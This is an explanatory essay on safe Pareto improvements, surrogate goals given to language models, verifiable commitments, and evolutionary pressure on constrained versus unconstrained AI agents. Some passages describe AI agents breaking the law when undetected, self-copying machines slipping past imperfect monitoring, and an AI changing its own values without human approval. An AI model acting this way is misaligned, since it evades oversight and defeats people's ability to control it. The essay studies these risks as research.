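1. Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and deleting such actions from the game does not affect how they play.
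2. If two games have no such actions left and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, representatives play them in the same way.

By the first assumption, the commissions would have ignored the unarmed options in the original game, leaving the payoffs in the table's second column. Their new instructions give them identical payoffs, shown in the last column. By the second assumption, they therefore demand the desert without armies exactly when they would have demanded it with armies. The countries' own payoffs change only when both commissions demand the desert, rising from −5 to 1. Each country gains 0.6 on average if that would have happened one time in ten, and loses nothing if it would never have happened.

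Neither country could safely disarm alone, so each instruction applies only if the other country has issued the same one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can use such conditional instructions to sustain any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided that default play gives each principal at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

The assumptions are mild but can fail. The first becomes implausible if the commissions can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. The second rules out any influence from labels or context, so a commission that would yield to an army but not to a visiting president would violate it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a full description of the game should include any context that matters.

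Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another example, two robots choose which project to work on and share a resource that the second robot controls. The first robot gains by stealing from the resource, so the second restricts access, and both work less efficiently. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing and adjust how much the robot values each project so that the choice between projects remains the same problem as before. Both owners end up better off, even though the second changes nothing.

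An owner who can commit like this might be tempted to take a larger share, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may retaliate, as people do when they reject unfair offers in ultimatum bargaining. They suggest that vengeful emotions and intuitions about fairness credibly commit many people to retaliating. This is where their argument is closest to Güth and Yaari's.

### Can a language model hold a surrogate goal?

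Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an entry in its business directory. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money, and another in which the threat was pointless, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and they sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

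The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Longer instructions produced more varied and sensible responses.

The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt this one.
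- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer a burning threat as it would answer the ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the scenario contains a burning threat, then has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally asks for a response to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
- The fourth method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

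Separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is only against a surrogate. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, its response must match its usual behaviour.

The main measure was how closely the model's responses to threats to burn money matched its original responses to ordinary threats. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check whether the new goal affected unrelated decisions.

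| Method | Match with original responses to threats | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answer only | Poor | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on general ability. But with the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 showed no such drop. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the researchers had three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

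The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The scenarios were also simpler than many real disputes. For example, Bob might respond to hostile adverts by running his own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to someone burning money. The most important limitation is that the experiment tested only whether an agent can behave as if it had the goal. It included no opponent who had to decide whether to believe the agent had that goal and which threat to make.

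### Why anyone would threaten the surrogate

If the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money and may keep making the advert threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, she would still make the advert threat, the agent would refuse more often, and Bob would suffer more of the harm he wanted to avoid.

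The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda proposes giving the surrogate slightly more weight instead. In the example with Alice and Bob, the agent could treat burning $95 like $100 of adverts, which would raise Alice's average gain from $140 to $141 and leave Bob's loss at $160. A larger discount could compensate Alice for some doubt about whether the agent is sincere. The change is then only approximately a safe Pareto improvement, because Alice may demand slightly more if threats are slightly more profitable.

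### Promises that others can check

To trust a surrogate goal, Alice needs to know how Bob's agent makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider this much transparency unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. They propose commitments that others can check afterwards from what the players did.

In one example, two countries dispute a stretch of sea. By default, each sends either its navy or a diplomatic announcement. If both send announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. The countries can instead agree to write down their choices, reveal them, and then follow the outcome of a lottery that depends on those choices. The lotteries turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so two announcements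 give each country 3.2, a navy against an announcement gives 5 and 2, and two navies give each −4. The choice is strategically the same as before, but no result is worse for either country. Nobody has to adopt a new goal, and anyone can see whether the countries obeyed the lottery.

The lottery with payoffs of 5 and 2 uses outcomes in which both countries claim the whole seaway, which neither would do by default. Changes to agents' goals usually depend on such unused options too. In the Demand Game, the unused options are the unarmed choices. In Alice's case, the unused option is burning money, which would achieve nothing against an ordinary agent. In the game of Chicken, where each player chooses to dare or swerve, no option is unused, and changing the agents' goals cannot produce a safe Pareto improvement.

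Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often improvements exist in random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Written-choice agreements produced improvements much more often, and larger ones, when players could also promise to pay each other. These agreements clearly outperformed changes to agents' goals. Payments even allow improvements in some versions of Chicken. Because random payoffs don't resemble any particular kind of conflict, the results can be used to compare the methods but not to estimate how often real disputes would allow an improvement.

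### Who chooses the improvement

Changing the agents' goals did have one advantage in these simulations. It tended to leave the players with less to argue about when several improvements were available, and such arguments could bring back the original conflict. As an example of such a disagreement, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an unarmed option to the Demand Game that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both countries choose it. Aliceland would prefer an agreement built on that option, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one.

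Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia would still avoid the war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can read each other's code and that renegotiate when their original demands would lead to conflict. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to renegotiate and is sure of at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. The players don't have to agree on a particular improvement first. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this result relies on players committing simultaneously and being able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

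An agent with a surrogate goal may be better for Bob than the default of an ordinary agent, but an agent that never gives in might be better still. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for improvements that work whatever strategies the players start with, so that the argument doesn't depend on one default.

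### What happens if other commitments come first

Once refusing a threat no longer hurts Bob, he has a reason to make his agent tougher. If it gave in to burning threats only half the time, his average loss would fall from $160 to $100. Alice would go back to adverts if she noticed, but Bob would benefit from a tougher agent that looked the same as before. If owners copied whichever agents served them best, such agents would spread, and threats against the surrogate would stop working for people like Alice.

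The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two standards that would rule this out. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under the second, which is stricter, it makes the demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent of a disputed resource from everyone meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent with that knowledge. The organisation has not settled which standard is necessary.

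The order of commitments matters for the same reason. If Bob fixes his demands before adding the surrogate goal, he can set them high, knowing that failure will do him little harm. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it sets the demands cares about the burning, so it has no such reason to inflate them. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

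Earlier commitments can also rule out a surrogate goal. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against its goals drifting from what people intended. But if a war made it impossible to reach any human, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even when doing so would prevent further destruction. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for this case and expects it to add very little risk. However, the AI would then have to judge for itself whether humans are out of reach and whether a new goal is merely a surrogate.

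## Whether AI agents bound to cooperate would stay in use

A principal can also commit by limiting what an AI agent can do. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) use the indirect evolutionary approach to study whether people would keep using such agents. In their model, people choose one of two AIs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A bound AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can do whatever its user prefers. Selection acts on the users' preferences. The AIs do not evolve, and each spreads only if more people choose it.

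### Who chooses the bound AI

Ao and Wu's example uses the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a bonus of 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting a cooperator. The bonus does not count towards fitness. People meet at random and play once. They cannot see each other's preferences, but before deciding how to play, they see which AI the other person has chosen.

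Without AI, a conditional cooperator prefers to cooperate only if the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Selfish people never cooperate, so cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1.

A bound AI removes doubt about whether its user will cooperate, so conditional cooperators who see that it is bound cooperate too. Against someone with an unconstrained AI, a user who binds their own AI gets 6 if that person is a conditional cooperator and 0 if they are selfish. Without the binding, both would defect and get 1. Binding therefore has the higher expected payoff if more than one in six users of unconstrained AI are conditional cooperators. Against another bound AI, a conditional cooperator gets 6 whether or not their own AI is bound.

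Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. They adopt the bound AI until 70 per cent of them have it. The remaining conditional cooperators then make up exactly one sixth of the people with unconstrained AI, so nobody gains by switching. Selfish people keep unconstrained AI because a bound AI would earn them 3 instead of 5 from other bound AIs and an average of 0.5 instead of 1 from everyone else.

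Users of the bound AI earn 3 from the 40 per cent who cooperate with them and nothing from the others, so they average 1.2. The remaining conditional cooperators earn 1.56, which brings the average for all conditional cooperators to 1.31. Selfish people earn 5 whenever they meet a bound AI and average 2.12. Everyone earns more than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain the most.

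### Why demand disappears

Since selfish people earn more, their preferences spread. The table follows the example as conditional cooperators become rarer.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the bound AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

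At one sixth, even the first person to use a bound AI no longer benefits from it. Nobody uses the bound AI, everyone defects, and selection stops because both types get the same payoff.

Without the bound AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent. Conditional cooperators who always defect earn as much as selfish people, so selection cannot remove them. The bound AI lets them act on their preferences, which exposes them to exploitation. A stronger taste for cooperation makes the eventual loss worse. If the bonus were 7 instead of 3, people would keep binding themselves until only one in ten was a conditional cooperator.

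The bound AI solves the problem of faked preferences, since nobody can appear bound without being bound. But it cannot defect against a selfish person it recognises, which is how conditional cooperators protect themselves when preferences are visible.

### Hidden constraints, loopholes and refusals

People may not always be able to tell which AI they are dealing with. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which AI agents publish a card listing details such as their provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify any limits on an agent's behaviour.

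If people see each other's AI only half the time, the bound AI induces cooperation half as often, and the cutoff doubles to one third. Adoption ends sooner, so more conditional cooperators remain. Greater observability therefore leaves fewer people with cooperative preferences here, although it protects those preferences in many of the older models. Ao and Wu prove this for observability above one third at these payoffs. Below that, they prove only that selfish people never do worse than conditional cooperators.

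Loopholes have the opposite effect. Suppose the constraint fails 10 per cent of the time and leaves the user free to defect. Other conditional cooperators still cooperate with a bound AI, because it is at least 90 per cent likely to cooperate with them. The occasional chance to defect makes the bound AI more attractive to its user, so people keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 0.155, slightly below one sixth.

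A right to refuse could make a larger difference. Suppose either person can call off the interaction after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get 0.5. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the bound AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Even selfish people adopt it, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Everyone earns 3, so selection no longer favours either type.

But the original equilibrium remains possible, because someone with a bound AI still values meeting an unconstrained AI at 1 on average, which is better than the 0.5 from refusing. In another equilibrium, conditional cooperators deal only with each other, and selfish people deal among themselves. If 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, they earn 0.75 and selfish people earn 0.95, so the share of conditional cooperators can fall even when it is below one sixth. Ao and Wu's model does not determine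 which equilibrium people would reach.

### Selection among the AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects competition to work against constrained AI, but for a different reason. Natural selection requires only that AIs vary, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread faster than others. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The less constrained agent can behave the same way most of the time and break the law when that is advantageous. Companies that use it do better, and others copy them. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection could act much faster on AI than on people.

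Hendrycks's argument holds other people's behaviour fixed. But a visible constraint can change that behaviour by working as a commitment, which is why Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators choose the bound AI. A company that cares only about profit counts as selfish in their model, and adopts a bound AI only if others can refuse to deal with it. The basic model doesn't include that option, so its prediction for such companies is the same as Hendrycks's.

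*The Selfish Machine* objects that people with foresight decide which AIs to copy, and may prefer docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. It does agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. But in Ao and Wu's model, people choose the AIs throughout, and demand for the constrained one still disappears because the preferences behind their choices change.

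Hendrycks's remedies include an artificial conscience, a module that blocks an agent's immoral actions. An agent with this module is close to a bound AI and may have the same weakness. Another proposal is a coalition of AIs against exploiters, which resembles the equilibrium in which everyone refuses to deal with unconstrained AI.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), selection acts on the AI itself. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before producing goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, which replaces it, and uses the rest of its output for goods. A copying error may create a machine that makes slightly more copies. People still control how much electricity each machine gets.

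If buyers understand the software perfectly, the price of machines that make too many copies of themselves can fall to zero, and firms would then lose money by giving them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and spread.

Even very accurate monitoring may not be enough. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer up to that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then produces a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroyed its copies every time they caught it, its descendants would still multiply by about 0.5 per cent per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that a small enough deviation can always spread this way. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

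This conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5 per cent of the time, and destroying its copies would more than cancel its advantage.

### Training a language model to have moral preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give GPT-4o two kinds of preferences from the economic literature. They fine-tuned a rational agent to maximise its own expected payoff and a moral agent to have *Homo moralis* preferences, with equal weight on the selfish and Kantian parts. Each agent learned from 400 worked examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first.

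The researchers then tested the agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs for each. When the first player cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary GPT-4o cooperated in return 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. The moral agent did so 89 per cent of the time and the rational agent never did. But the rational agent always cooperated when it moved first, although defecting would have been better given its own stated beliefs. Models also differed before any fine-tuning, with o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperating in this game.

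Some of the differences carried over to other tasks. The researchers asked how willing the agents were to buy a driverless car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rational agent's average answer was 87.5 if the other passenger was a coworker and 20 if it was a family member. The moral agent's averages were 67 and 66, respectively.

These tests show that developers can at least roughly instil a chosen preference. They do not show whether selection would keep it, because an agent's success did not affect how common it became. Another test, in which two agents repeatedly set prices as competing firms, provides some of the data needed to judge this. Lu and colleagues found that the moral agent tended to stick to a price, which allowed the rational agent to earn more. The table estimates profits per round from the average prices and demand formula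 they report.

| Instructions emphasised | Moral agent facing moral | Moral agent facing rational | Rational agent facing moral | Rational agent facing rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 28.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| Competition | 20.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 22.4 |

If profit determined which agents spread, the rational agent would take over when the instructions emphasised long-run profit. A few rational agents among moral ones would earn 30.5 while the moral ones earned 28.6, and a few moral agents among rational ones would earn less than the majority. When the instructions emphasised competition, either type would earn more than the other while it was rare, so the two might coexist. But the moral agent's advantage would be only 0.3, which is too small to rely on with only two or three runs per pairing.

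*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) tests survival in simulations that start with eight language-model agents, two of each of four moral types. When the agents could not see each other's types, those that cooperated with everyone survived in all four runs. Reciprocal agents survived in only two, partly because they mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. The success of unconditional cooperators is surprising given the theorems on hidden preferences, but four small runs are weak evidence against those theorems.

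### People, products and the pace of change

Ao and Wu's bound AI is vulnerable because it cooperates with everyone. They cite Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs able to inspect each other can cooperate selectively. With the payoffs used here, even selfish people would want an AI that cooperated with others of its kind and defected against the rest, because they would earn 3 from each fellow user and still get 1 from everyone else. Conditional cooperators would then no longer be at a disadvantage. But the AI would need a reliable way to check how other agents behave, which a card listing their provider and capabilities does not offer.

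Random matching also makes exploitation easier than it might be in practice. People who can see each other's AI could look for partners whose AI is bound to cooperate, and partner choice can protect cooperative preferences. The assumption that people play only once matters too. In repeated dealings, an unconstrained AI can stop cooperating with someone who cheats, so conditional cooperators have less need to bind themselves. A bound AI must keep cooperating with the cheat, which makes it a worse choice the longer the relationship lasts.

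The most doubtful assumption is that the same two AIs remain available long enough for human preferences to evolve. As usual in the indirect evolutionary approach, preferences change much more slowly than behaviour. Success in dealings handled by AI must also have enough influence on which preferences people pass on or imitate.

Ao and Wu show the direction of change but not its speed. When the share of conditional cooperators is 40 per cent, the whole population earns 1.80 on average, compared with 1 without AI. If preferences take generations to shift, most of that gain could last for decades. Developers release new AI models every few months, so selective agents, or marketplaces that exclude unconstrained agents, could appear long before the share of conditional cooperators falls far.
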